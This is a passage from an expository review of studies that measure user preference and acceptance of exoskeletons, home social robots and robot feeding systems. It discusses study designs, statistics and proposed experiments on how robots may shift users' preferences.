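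estimated utility + 0.45 × uncertainty > t₁

where uncertainty is the standard deviation of the estimate. With t₁ at 0, a gait with an estimated utility of −0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.3 just qualifies, because −0.1 + 0.135 = 0.035. The rule gives uncertain gaits the benefit of the doubt. Li, Tucker and colleagues consider this reasonable because an occasional bad gait is tolerable for their participants, unlike a failure that could cause serious harm. Once the estimate is clearly below the threshold, ROIAL stops trying similar gaits.

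From the remaining candidates, the program picks the gait whose rating is expected to provide the most information. This favours gaits whose ratings the program cannot predict but the wearer can give confidently. A choice among four labels can provide up to two bits of information, compared with one bit from a choice between two gaits.

Three people without disabilities tested ROIAL on Atalante. The researchers varied step length, step duration and the tilt of the pelvis in two directions, which gave 1,750 possible gaits. Each person completed 30 training trials, covering less than 2% of the gaits, and then 10 validation trials without knowing that training had ended.

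All three users strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvic tilt in either direction, but they disagreed about the length and duration of steps. Step duration and side-to-side tilt mattered most to the two more experienced users, and forward tilt to the one who had never used an exoskeleton. With only three people, this difference could easily reflect individual taste rather than experience.

Most of ROIAL's predicted labels were within one category of the label the wearer gave. This is a lenient test, because the labels were "very bad", "bad", "neutral" and "good", and a program that always predicted "neutral" would miss only the gaits the wearer called "very bad".

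The validation trials also left out every gait that ROIAL predicted to be "very bad", to spare the participants discomfort, so they couldn't show how often ROIAL had wrongly ruled out a gait that the wearer would have liked. ROIAL separated these gaits from the rest fairly accurately in simulations, but the simulated users followed the same kind of rating model that ROIAL assumes.

Li, Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings were noisy. A wearer comparing two consecutive gaits has to remember only the previous one, but to rate gaits consistently they have to remember all their earlier experience. The researchers also say that firm conclusions would require tests with people who have paralysis, for whom Atalante was designed.

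A more recent method collects similar answers but uses less of the information in them. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, had nine healthy adults rate ankle or elbow assistance as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable, and compare pairs of settings, with ties allowed. The method converts the ratings, which appear to measure acceptance directly, into comparisons in which an acceptable setting counts as better than an ambiguous one. It gives each rating at most half the weight of a direct comparison.

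Converting the ratings to comparisons discards how acceptable the settings were overall. If a wearer rated every setting unacceptable, the method would derive no comparisons, just as if they had rated every setting acceptable. A researcher would need the original labels to learn whether any setting was acceptable. This loss doesn't matter for the study's aim, which was to use answers from one walking speed or load to help predict preferences at another. With five settings tried in each condition, sharing answers this way raised the correlation with the map estimated from a person's full data from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow.

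### Tuning a hip exoskeleton by feel

Wearers can also adjust an exoskeleton themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 people who had never used an exoskeleton tuned one that pushed each thigh backwards and forwards during a stride. They used a thumbstick to change four timings: the two moments when the push changed direction and the two when it was strongest. The peak torque stayed at 12 newton-metres.

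Participants tuned the device while walking on a treadmill, with the pattern of assistance displayed on a screen. Everyone began with the same setting and stopped when they thought they had found the one they preferred. This took 10.9 minutes on average and never more than 16.2. The median participant tried about 30 settings, and the average time per setting was 18.7 seconds. Their final choices varied widely, with one of the timings differing by up to 22.5% of a stride between participants.

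Walking with the chosen setting used 16.6% less energy than walking in the exoskeleton when it provided no torque. The saving ranged from 12.2% to 21.6% between participants. Wearing the device takes some effort, so the researchers estimate that the saving would be 13.1% compared with not wearing it.

These figures show the benefit of assistance, but not how much the tuning contributed. The researchers did not measure energy use at the starting setting, which might already have saved nearly as much. They did test moving one timing at a time to 4% or 8% of a stride earlier or later than the participant had chosen. None of the four timings had a statistically significant effect on the energy saved. In 14 of the 16 altered conditions, the results were precise enough to show that the average saving was within five percentage points of the saving at the chosen setting.

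Participants were also asked to find their preferred setting "that reduces walking effort", so the study can't show whether people would choose an energy-saving setting if nobody mentioned effort.

### A favourite or a good-enough setting?

A person who stops tuning when satisfied may not have found the setting they like best. Suppose their current setting has a utility of 0.6 and they think there is a one-in-ten chance that the next one will have a utility of 0.9. The expected gain from trying it is 0.03. If they feel that another 19 seconds of testing would lower their utility by 0.05, they will stop and call the current setting their preference, even if a better one exists.

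Some of the participants' behaviour suggests that they were looking for the setting they liked best. Although everyone started from the same settings, they ended up with very different ones. On average, they moved the point where the backward push switches to a forward push from 50% of the stride to 44.2%, closer to the timings that earlier studies had found by minimising energy use. One person tried 111 settings, which is probably more than someone would try if they were willing to accept the first comfortable one.

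But the search was often incomplete. Schäfer and colleagues told participants to try the full range of each timing, yet some explored in only one direction from the starting point. Each person typically explored about half the range that the group covered. Participants changed only one timing in 97.5% of adjustments, so they could easily miss a combination that felt better only when two timings changed together. Their adjustments also didn't get smaller over time, though one might expect them to if participants were closing in on a favourite.

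Energy use did not change significantly when timing shifted within 8% of a stride, but this doesn't mean that participants were indifferent to those shifts, because two settings can use the same energy and feel quite different. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen settings whose benefits were robust to small changes. Energy use may also simply be insensitive to timing in this range, or 11 people may have been too few to detect a difference.

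A more direct test would have been easy to add. Participants already walked for several minutes with each of the altered settings, in random order, and with the one they had chosen, so the researchers could have asked which they preferred without saying which was their own. If participants consistently picked their own, they preferred it at least to similar settings. If they often picked another, they had probably stopped tuning once the setting felt good enough.

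Letting a program choose which settings to try next can make the search more thorough. In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), an algorithm suggested settings for four parameters, and wearers repeatedly chose between two of them. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues used a similar approach for six parameters of a hip exoskeleton. Their program settled on a preferred setting after 20 rounds of comparisons, with a validation accuracy of 90.7%. The preferred settings also reduced metabolic rate by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with unassisted walking. But wearers who can only choose between two settings can't report whether either is good enough.

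The hip study didn't test acceptance either, because participants could not reduce the strength of the assistance or turn it off. After tuning, they rated statements about their sense of control, such as that the exoskeleton moved as they wanted it to. Their average sense of control was 0.80 out of 1 when the device provided no torque and 0.49 with their preferred assistance. Some might have given up the energy saving to feel more in control if that had been an option.

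### Do people return to the same setting?

If a chosen setting reflects a stable preference, the person should choose something similar when they tune the device again. In the hip study, each participant tuned the device only once. In an earlier study, *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) asked 24 people, half of them new to the technology and half knowledgeable about it, to tune an ankle exoskeleton repeatedly.

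Participants touched points on a blank grid on a tablet. One axis changed the peak torque and the other changed its timing, but participants didn't know what they were adjusting, so they had to rely on how the assistance felt. They settled on a preference in 105 seconds on average.

The standard deviation of a person's choices between trials averaged 1.7 newton-metres for strength and 1.5% of the gait cycle for timing. Across the group, preferences ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres for strength and from 54.1% to 59.2% of the gait cycle for timing. This average was therefore about 15% of the group's range for strength and 29% for timing.

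People differ more clearly in the strength they prefer than in the timing. If preferences are roughly normally distributed, a range of 5.1 percentage points in preferred timing among 24 people implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, slightly less than the variation within one person. A single trial would therefore give little evidence of whether two people truly prefer different timings. For strength, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 2.9 newton-metres between people, well above the 1.7 within one person.

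Preferences varied partly because they changed with experience. People new to exoskeletons chose stronger assistance as the experiment went on, and knowledgeable participants preferred stronger assistance than the newcomers did. *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (University of Michigan, 2022) reports that users' height and weight had no effect on the settings they preferred, so an expert who tuned the device from body measurements could have missed what the user wanted. But a user's first choice may be a cautious one that they would revise after more practice.

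Repeatability is good evidence that people weren't choosing at random, but it doesn't prove that they found their favourite setting. Someone who starts from the same point each time and stops at the first comfortable setting will also be consistent. Researchers could distinguish these cases by starting the same person from opposite ends of the range. A person with a clear favourite should end up near it from both directions, while one who stops at the first comfortable setting should tend to stay on the side where they started. Schäfer and colleagues recommend random starting points for future studies of self-tuning, to avoid biasing the search.

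### Selling two minutes of walking

A tuned setting shows what someone chose but not how strongly they preferred it. Medrano and colleagues measured strength of preference by finding how much they had to pay people to walk uphill with and without an exoskeleton.

Participants bid in a Vickrey, or second-price, auction, in which bidders cannot see each other's bids. They were selling two minutes of walking, so the lowest bidder won, walked for two minutes and was paid the second-lowest bid. Everyone else rested and earned nothing.

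The rule gives people a reason to bid honestly. Suppose the least a participant would accept for two minutes is 60 cents. If they bid 60 cents and the lowest rival bid is 70, they win and receive 70 cents, 10 more than their minimum. A bid of 65 cents would have earned them the same amount, and a bid of 75 would have lost. If they instead bid 50 cents and the lowest rival bid is 55, they have to walk for 55 cents, which is less than their minimum. Changing their bid can't raise the payment for a walk they win, so it can only make them win walks that pay less than their minimum or lose walks that pay more.

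Sixteen able-bodied people used a commercial ankle exoskeleton, the Dephy ExoBoot. They entered a series of auctions over 50 to 70 minutes on a treadmill with a 10-degree slope, and walked for about 31 minutes on average. They walked in ordinary shoes and with the powered exoskeleton on separate days, in random order. Ten of them also had a session with the exoskeleton switched off. The researchers told participants that the device might help or hinder them, so they would not assume it was useful.

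The rival bidders were computer programs whose bids rose as they "walked", following a pattern from three pilot participants. The human participants believed until the end that they were competing against people in other places. Using programs made the sessions easier to run and more comparable, but the results depend on the participants having believed their rivals were human.

Repeating the auction also weakens the incentive to bid honestly. When a participant loses, a rival has to walk and bids higher afterward. Someone who noticed this could bid high early on to rest, then earn more once the rivals were tired. To discourage this strategy, Medrano and colleagues varied the length of the sessions and repeatedly told participants that honest bidding was best. If someone inflated every bid by the same proportion, the percentage differences between conditions would stay the same.

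### The area between two price curves

As people got tired, they asked for more money. The researchers fitted each person's bids in each condition with an exponential curve,

price(t) = k × exp(rt)

where k is the starting price, r is the rate of increase and t is the time spent walking. They corrected for how often each person won, because someone who walks more also tires faster. The area under the curve gives the total price of 30 minutes of continuous walking, and the area between two curves gives the difference in value between two conditions.

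Suppose a person's price starts at 40 cents a minute and grows at 3% a minute in ordinary shoes but 2% with the exoskeleton. Over 30 minutes, the totals are $19.46 and $16.44. The exoskeleton is worth $3.02 to this person, or 15.5% of the total in ordinary shoes.

The table shows the study's average results as percentages of the price in ordinary shoes. The last two columns are recalculated from the reported means and standard deviations.

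| Comparison | People | Average value | Reported p-value | Two-tailed p-value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered exoskeleton against ordinary shoes | 16 | +5.8% | 0.24 | 0.47 | −10.8% to +22.4% |
| Unpowered exoskeleton against ordinary shoes | 10 | −31.8% | 0.03 | 0.052 | −64.0% to +0.4% |
| Powered exoskeleton against unpowered exoskeleton | 10 | +33.8% | 0.01 | 0.02 | +6.5% to +61.1% |

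On average, the assistance roughly offset the burden of wearing the exoskeleton. People wanted about a third more money to walk uphill with it switched off than in ordinary shoes, and switching it on brought their price back to about the same level as in shoes. The powered device's benefit over ordinary shoes was too small to distinguish from zero, and that is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to wear it. A researcher who compared only the powered and unpowered device would miss this and conclude that it was a success.

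### Why the p-values need correcting

Medrano and colleagues say they used two-tailed tests, which check for a difference in either direction. But their p-values match one-tailed tests, which check only one direction and give p-values half as large. For the unpowered device, the mean of −31.8% is 2.24 times its standard error of 14.2%. With ten people, this gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.052 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.026, which rounds to the paper's 0.03.

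The correction moves the p-value for the cost of wearing the unpowered device just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A one-tailed test would be defensible if the researchers had predicted the direction and said so. It would still be surprising if carrying extra weight uphill cost people nothing, but the estimate is imprecise, with plausible values from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds of the price of walking.

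The value of the assistance remains statistically significant (p = 0.02), although it wouldn't pass a Bonferroni correction for the three tests. The difference between the powered device and ordinary shoes was not significant under either calculation. The device could still have value, because the confidence interval includes a benefit of more than 20%.

### Differences between people and between days

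The 5.8% average combines people who benefited with people who didn't. For nine participants, the value of the powered exoskeleton exceeded the study's margin for day-to-day variation, with an average gain of 27.8%. Four found it worse than ordinary shoes by more than that margin, and three fell within it. For the overall average to be 5.8%, these last seven must have averaged about −22%.

The margin comes from four people who repeated the session in ordinary shoes on other days. On average, the standard deviation of a person's total price was 3.38% of that person's mean. The difference between two sessions varies more than the price from a single session, so the researchers calculated the smallest change unlikely to be due to chance as 1.96 × √2 × 3.38%, or about 9.4%.

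This is impressive consistency for a price that people set themselves, but four people are too few to show that others would be as consistent. Those four also repeated only the session in ordinary shoes. A person's price with the exoskeleton might vary more as they adapt to its push or the novelty wears off. If so, 9.4% is too narrow a margin, and some of the apparent differences between people could be due to chance.

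### What a price adds to a ranking

A price can measure acceptance and preference on the same scale. The lowest payment for which someone will walk makes walking as good as the alternative, which in this experiment was resting without pay. If resting has a utility of b and walking with a given device has a utility of u, both in dollars, this price is b − u. Subtracting one condition's price from another's cancels b and leaves the difference between the two utilities.

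The auction can show whether someone's preference for the powered exoskeleton over ordinary shoes is worth 20 cents or $10 for half an hour of walking, whereas a ranking would show only that the preference exists. The auction can also show whether that preference outweighs a drawback such as the cost of renting the device, and whether someone would rather rest than walk in either the exoskeleton or the shoes at a given rate of pay. The comparisons in COSPAR and the self-tuned settings cannot provide this information, and ROIAL's labels provide only a rough version of it.

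Prices are harder to compare between people. A dollar may matter more to a student than to someone with a high salary, so a higher price doesn't necessarily mean that a person dislikes walking more. Medrano and colleagues deal with this by dividing by each person's price in ordinary shoes. But that price also depends on fitness and on what else the person could be doing. If two people both gain $3 from the exoskeleton, and their prices in ordinary shoes are $10 and $30, their gains are 30% and 10%.

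The dollar value of the assistance also depends on how the gain is averaged. The paper multiplies the average gain of 5.8% by the average price of $58.50 an hour to get $3.40 an hour. But the average totals for half an hour were $29.20 in ordinary shoes and $25.40 with the powered exoskeleton, a difference of $3.80, or $7.60 an hour. The results differ because the first method gives each person's percentage equal weight, while the second gives more weight to people with high prices.

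Even the hourly price is hard to reconcile with the bids. The average bid across all conditions was 75 cents for two minutes, or $11.25 for half an hour, well below $29.20. A few people with very steep price curves could explain part of the gap. The calculation may also have treated prices for two minutes as prices for one. That error would double every total but leave the percentages unchanged, so the percentages are safer to use.

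A single price also combines effort, comfort, noise, appearance and anything else that matters to the wearer, so it is a good summary but doesn't show an engineer what to change. Comparing the powered and unpowered device separates the assistance from the burden of wearing the device, but it doesn't separate the weight from the discomfort. The researchers would need further conditions, such as a lighter device or a quieter motor, to price each factor separately.

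The auction measured the value of one short, strenuous activity for healthy people with an average age of 26. In a separate study, Medrano and colleagues found that the exoskeleton was worth less on level ground. All of the participants could walk without it. For a person with paralysis who uses a device like Atalante, researchers would have no price for walking in ordinary shoes to subtract, and the alternative to the device might be a wheelchair or waiting for someone to help.

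## Household and feeding robots in daily use

In the exoskeleton auction, each bid covered two minutes of walking. Someone with a robot at home decides every day whether to use it, without laboratory staff to set it up. They have to find space for it, deal with its faults and live with other people's opinions of it. Continued use shows whether the robot is worth this trouble after its novelty has worn off, which an hour in a laboratory cannot show.

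### Seventy robots for six months

For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk placed robots in 70 homes for six months and used questionnaires and interviews to find out why people refused or abandoned them. The robot, Karotz, was rabbit-shaped and 30 centimetres high, with moving ears. Participants got it free, and it could play the radio, read out the news and weather, give reminders and make random remarks.

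The same researchers interviewed 21 of the participants up to six times (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2018, *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*). They held 21 interviews two weeks before the robot arrived, 21 on the day it came, 18 after two weeks, 17 after a month, 13 after two months and 7 after six months.

These numbers give only a rough idea of when people gave up. The researchers say that some stopped using the robot and left the study, but someone could also miss an interview and still use the robot. The losses averaged about 21% a month over the first two months and 14% a month after that. The novelty wore off after about two months, so there is no sign of a rush to leave once the robot was no longer new.

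People can stop using a robot for different reasons. They may dislike something it does. One man found Karotz annoying at night because it made noise, but he learned to silence it. They may also find that the robot adds nothing to what they already own, as phones and radios could do most of what Karotz did. Or they may lose interest. A 22-year-old woman in a student dorm compared Karotz to a toy that eventually becomes boring.

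In the model from the first section, dislike means the robot's behaviour has low utility, and lack of usefulness means the outside option is nearly as good or better. When novelty wears off, the utility falls even though the robot behaves as before. Usage records look the same in all three cases because they only show that the robot is switched off. Researchers could distinguish the cases by changing one thing at a time. If people start using a quieter version of the robot again, the noise was probably the problem. If a new game revives their interest for only a week, novelty probably mattered more.

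De Graaf and colleagues conclude that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use to attract people at first, and must do something relevant to keep them. Yet most of those interviewed after six months said they valued the robot's company more than its practical functions. Because these people had kept the robot, their answers may explain why they did so but not why others gave it up.

### When the unhappy users leave

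Ratings over time can also be distorted when people leave a study. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016) reports that people's evaluations of the robot in the same 70-home project fell at first and later rose. The researchers relate the rise to the mere-exposure effect, in which people like something more as it becomes familiar. But an average could also rise because people with low ratings left, even if nobody changed their mind. If five people rate a robot 2 and five rate it 4, the average is 3, but it becomes 4 if the first five leave.

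The interviews can be used to check this. The researchers coded 1,663 experiences that people described and reported the percentage of each kind. After two months, 13 people described 330 experiences, of which 8% (about 26) concerned the robot's benefits. After six months, 7 people described 194, of which 11% (about 21) concerned benefits. The number per person rose from about two to three, but the seven who stayed may have been the most enthusiastic all along.

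Emotional attachment, by contrast, rose from 2% of experiences after two months (about 7 mentions) to 8% after six (about 16 mentions). Mentions more than doubled while the number of people nearly halved, so dropout alone cannot explain the increase. Some people probably did become more attached, but the interviewers adapted their questions to each stage and may have asked more about attachment at the end. The counts may also contain an error, because the published overall figure for attachment is 0%, which doesn't fit the figures for the separate interviews.

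Long-term use can also reflect habit. De Graaf and colleagues treat the end of novelty and the start of a habit as separate processes, because most participants had not settled into sustained use when the novelty wore off. They cite research in which a new behaviour took 66 days on average to become habitual, with a range of 18 to 254. A study that ends after a month could therefore miss both.

### Recording what people do with a robot

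People may misreport how often they used Karotz, but an electronic log doesn't show why someone switched a robot on. *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage* (Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park, 2022) therefore combined logs with older adults' descriptions of living with a social robot. *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) combined self-reports with observation in a study of 321 children aged eight and nine who had Cozmo, a small toy robot, at home.

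Robot vacuum cleaners take over a chore that people already do, so researchers can also check whether households prefer the robot to their old way of cleaning. *Robots in the Wild* followed the Roomba in 30 households for six months through 149 home visits. In *Will Your Household Adopt Your New Robot?*, researchers gave a Roomba to nine households and studied their cleaning habits before and after it arrived. The earlier habits show how each household would clean without the robot. A family that puts away its old vacuum cleaner has shown that it prefers the robot for at least some of the cleaning, but not that it likes how the robot moves around the furniture.

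### How much should a feeding robot decide?

A person who cannot feed themselves may have to wait for a caregiver if they refuse a feeding robot, whereas someone who refuses a robot rabbit that reads the weather loses very little. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a laboratory study in which ten people with limited mobility tried a robot arm that fed them fruit with a fork.

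After the user chose a piece of fruit, three decisions remained: how to skewer it, when to approach the mouth and at what angle to offer the bite. In the low-autonomy mode, the user made all three and the robot carried them out. In each partially autonomous mode, the robot made one of them. The researchers also showed participants deliberate errors in the partially autonomous modes, such as a failed attempt to pick up the food.

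The modes showed no statistically significant difference in how much control people felt they had or whether they would use the robot daily. An online test, in which eight more people watched videos of an actor, also found none. The conclusion that more autonomy is not always better therefore rests mainly on finding no clear difference in small samples, which could easily miss a real one.

The comparison also provides little evidence about full autonomy, because no version in this test automated all three decisions. Automating one of them did not noticeably reduce people's effort. Participants had used a fully autonomous version in an earlier test, but only to compare speeds and ways of giving commands. The design may also have favoured low autonomy, because the researchers made sure that the actions users chose would work.

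In individual comments, one participant wanted to give a single command and then control only the robot's speed. Another wanted the robot to act on its own until something went wrong, and then ask what to do. People rated voice control higher when eating alone and a web interface higher when eating with someone, although one participant said that voice control let him carry on a conversation.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also asked how many errors people would tolerate. The average answers were about 30% for failures to pick up food and 25% for failures to bring it to the mouth. The question did not specify whether the alternative was a better robot, a caregiver or no meal.

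The six participants with greater mobility limitations rated the robot more useful than the other four did. The researchers suggest that people with more mobility expect more of a robot. Another explanation is that the more mobile participants had better alternatives. One of the participants with greater limitations said the robot had faults but "totally beats going hungry". His comment shows that he would use the robot, but nearly any robot that delivered food would be better than going hungry.

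### Meals outside the laboratory

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested a later system with five participants and one "community researcher", a man with quadriplegia who had helped develop it. Each ate a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, office or conference room. They used a web app to pick each bite and could pause or redirect the robot. The usability grades in the table come from a standard questionnaire on which C is average.

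| User | Can feed themselves | Bites eaten | Median time per bite | Successful pick-ups | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | never | 15 | 2 min 26 s | 79% | D |
| Person 2 | never | 24 | 1 min 10 s | 65% | C |
| Person 3 | sometimes | 31 | 1 min 0 s | 69% | F |
| Person 4 | never | 30 | 1 min 10 s | 88% | A+ |
| Person 5 | sometimes | 23 | 1 min 15 s | 79% | B+ |
| Community researcher | never | 14 | 1 min 41 s | 78% | A |

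Person 3 ate the most bites and had the fastest ones, but gave the robot the worst grade. He already had a way of feeding himself that did much of what the robot did, and he thought the robot would be more useful to people without one. This fits the idea that having a good alternative makes people harder to please. It doesn't explain all the grades, since Person 5 could also sometimes feed herself but gave a B+, and Person 1, who never could, gave a D after using a slower version of the robot.

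The researchers cite the 2020 study for the claim that 80% success at picking up food is enough for practical use, but the average tolerance reported in that study implies a threshold of 70%. Four of the six participants exceeded 70% over the whole meal. Only Person 4 reached 80%, though the other three came within two percentage points of it.

Users generally rated the robot above caregivers for control over what and when they ate, and for their sense of independence, even though the robot was slow. For comparison, people without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite.

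The community researcher then used the robot at home for five days, eating ten meals in his wheelchair or in bed. Researchers set it up, cut the food and stayed to monitor the software. He managed to eat while watching television, while a caregiver did the laundry, and alongside a caregiver who was also eating. He had also hoped to eat while working, but using the robot took too much of his attention.

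He also complained that the fork approached at eye level however he adjusted the robot. The lighting sometimes made face detection so unreliable that he didn't want the robot to approach by itself, so he found an arm position from which one button press would bring the fork to his mouth. His caregivers worried that the robot could pick up too few of the foods he liked.

The user ate all ten meals with the robot, but the study had planned those meals around it, so this doesn't show that he preferred it each time. His plans for future use are better evidence of his preferences. He would use it for pizza but not for ramen, and he enjoyed it more at dinner than at breakfast, when he felt he should be working. He also expected that if setup took too long, his caregivers would say "Let me just feed you", and he thought that would be reasonable.

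### What steady use can show

Suppose a researcher thinks a user is equally likely to like the way a robot feeds them (utility 1) or dislike it (utility −1). If the user's alternative to the robot has utility b, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that they choose the robot. The table compares a user whose alternative is tolerable (b = 0) with one whose alternative is very bad (b = −4).

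| Outside option | Uses it if they like it | Uses it if they dislike it | Chance they like it, after seeing them use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Very bad | 99% | 95% | 51% |

Seeing the second person use the robot hardly changes the researcher's initial 50% estimate that this person likes it. Even ten uses in a row would raise the estimate to only about 60%, and that assumes each decision is independent. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because the person faces the same poor alternative every time. A refusal is much stronger evidence, raising the chance that the person dislikes the robot to about 88%.

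People with poor alternatives to a robot may still prefer it, but their use of it is weak evidence of that preference. Their reasons for wanting it can be better evidence. Tyler Schrenk, the first community researcher on the project, had long let only his mother feed him and sometimes went without food rather than let others do it. He wanted a robot because "it would be me feeding me". He died before the home trial, and his friend took his place.

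The friend gave a similar reason. He sometimes disliked how people fed him, and he found it "weirdly empowering" to feed himself without frustration, even if it took three times as long. He already had people who could feed him faster, but he was willing to give up time for control. One participant in the 2020 study liked being able to eat quietly without having to talk to anyone.

These comments are stronger evidence of preference than a count of meals, but they come from very few people. The man who used the robot at home was a co-author of the paper, and Nanavati and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce bias. How much he valued independence may also depend on the quality of his care. Someone whose caregivers fed them exactly as they wished might see less reason to put up with the robot's speed.

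### When the robot changes the preference

At the start of the five days, the man wanted to eat while working, but he came to think that food deserved his attention more than finishing work did. He may have discovered something about what he valued, or he may have given up a goal that the robot could not help him achieve. Either way, he would have rated a robot by a different standard at the end of the week than at the start.

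Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that such changes are a general problem for robots that learn what people want. Their argument has three steps:

1. A robot that adapts to a person changes how that person behaves.
2. Behaviour can create preferences as well as express them. Someone who does something often may come to like it.
3. A robot that adapts to a person's preferences is therefore likely to change them.

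Robots may have more influence than other technology because they are physically present. There is evidence that people follow a robot's instructions more readily than a tablet's, and that they sometimes change their answers to match those of a group of robots. A robot programmed to predict its user accurately could also improve its predictions by making the user more predictable.

Franklin and Ashton's argument makes it plausible that robots change preferences, but without an experiment it cannot show how often or how much. They also conclude that any change in behaviour caused by a robot produces new preferences, but their second step supports only the weaker claim that such a change can produce them. A person who eats more slowly because the robot is slow might, even after a year, still want to eat faster.

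Even a small shift in users' preferences toward what the robot does would complicate measurement. Suppose a user wants the fork to stop 4 centimetres from their mouth and the robot stops at 8. After a month, the robot stops at 6 centimetres and the user now says 6 is ideal. The robot would score perfectly on a test of whether it had learned the preference, although half of the 4-centimetre improvement came from the change in the user's preference.

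That isn't necessarily bad. The user may have learned from experience what suits them, for example by finding that 4 centimetres was uncomfortably close when they coughed. Alternatively, they may have become habituated to the extra distance and stopped noticing it. Or the robot's behaviour may have influenced them, moving their preference towards its own setting, perhaps because it kept suggesting that distance.

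### Experiments that could separate the causes

Researchers could start by asking users to choose between the same two options, such as stopping distances of 4 and 8 centimetres, on the first day, after a month and after three months. Users should try both options each time, and some should be asked twice on the same day. If answers differ as much within a day as between months, the apparent change may be noise. Adding help from a caregiver as a third option would show whether the robot had also become more or less acceptable.

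Repeated choices can show that a preference changed, but not why. To test for habituation, researchers could take a user who has lived with a setting of 8 centimetres for a month, return them to their earlier setting of 4 for two weeks, and then let them choose again. If they had merely got used to 8, their liking for 4 should recover as it becomes familiar. If they had learned that 4 was awkward when they coughed, they should still reject it. They might also reject it because of a lasting influence on their preference, so this test doesn't separate influence from learning.

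Comparison groups are needed to tell whether users are learning which distance suits them or are being swayed by the one they started with. Researchers could randomly assign some users to a robot that starts at 4 centimetres and others to one that starts at 8, then let everyone try both. If people are learning what suits them, the two groups' average choices should move closer together as they gain experience. If each group continues to favour its starting distance, familiarity or influence is the more likely explanation.

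Within each group, some robots could adapt to the user while others kept a fixed setting. Users would become familiar with both kinds, so a larger shift in preference with the adaptive robots would suggest that adaptation itself influenced preferences. To make the comparison fair, the fixed robots would need to spend a similar amount of time at each distance, perhaps by replaying another user's adjustments, as one version of the ball-shaped robot did in the questionnaire experiment. Another group without a robot would show how much preferences change for other reasons, such as a change in health.

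Researchers should also follow everyone who starts using the robot, including those who stop. Otherwise, users could appear to have grown fonder of it only because those who liked it less had left.

For people who depend on a feeding robot, going back to a worse setting could mean a worse meal. A caregiver should be available throughout, and participants should be able to ask for one without explaining why. This would also make the results easier to interpret, because participants would not have to choose the robot to eat on time. Researchers could set up the robot themselves in some weeks and have the caregiver do it in others. If participants chose the robot only when researchers set it up, that would show they liked eating with it but didn't think it was worth their caregiver's effort.
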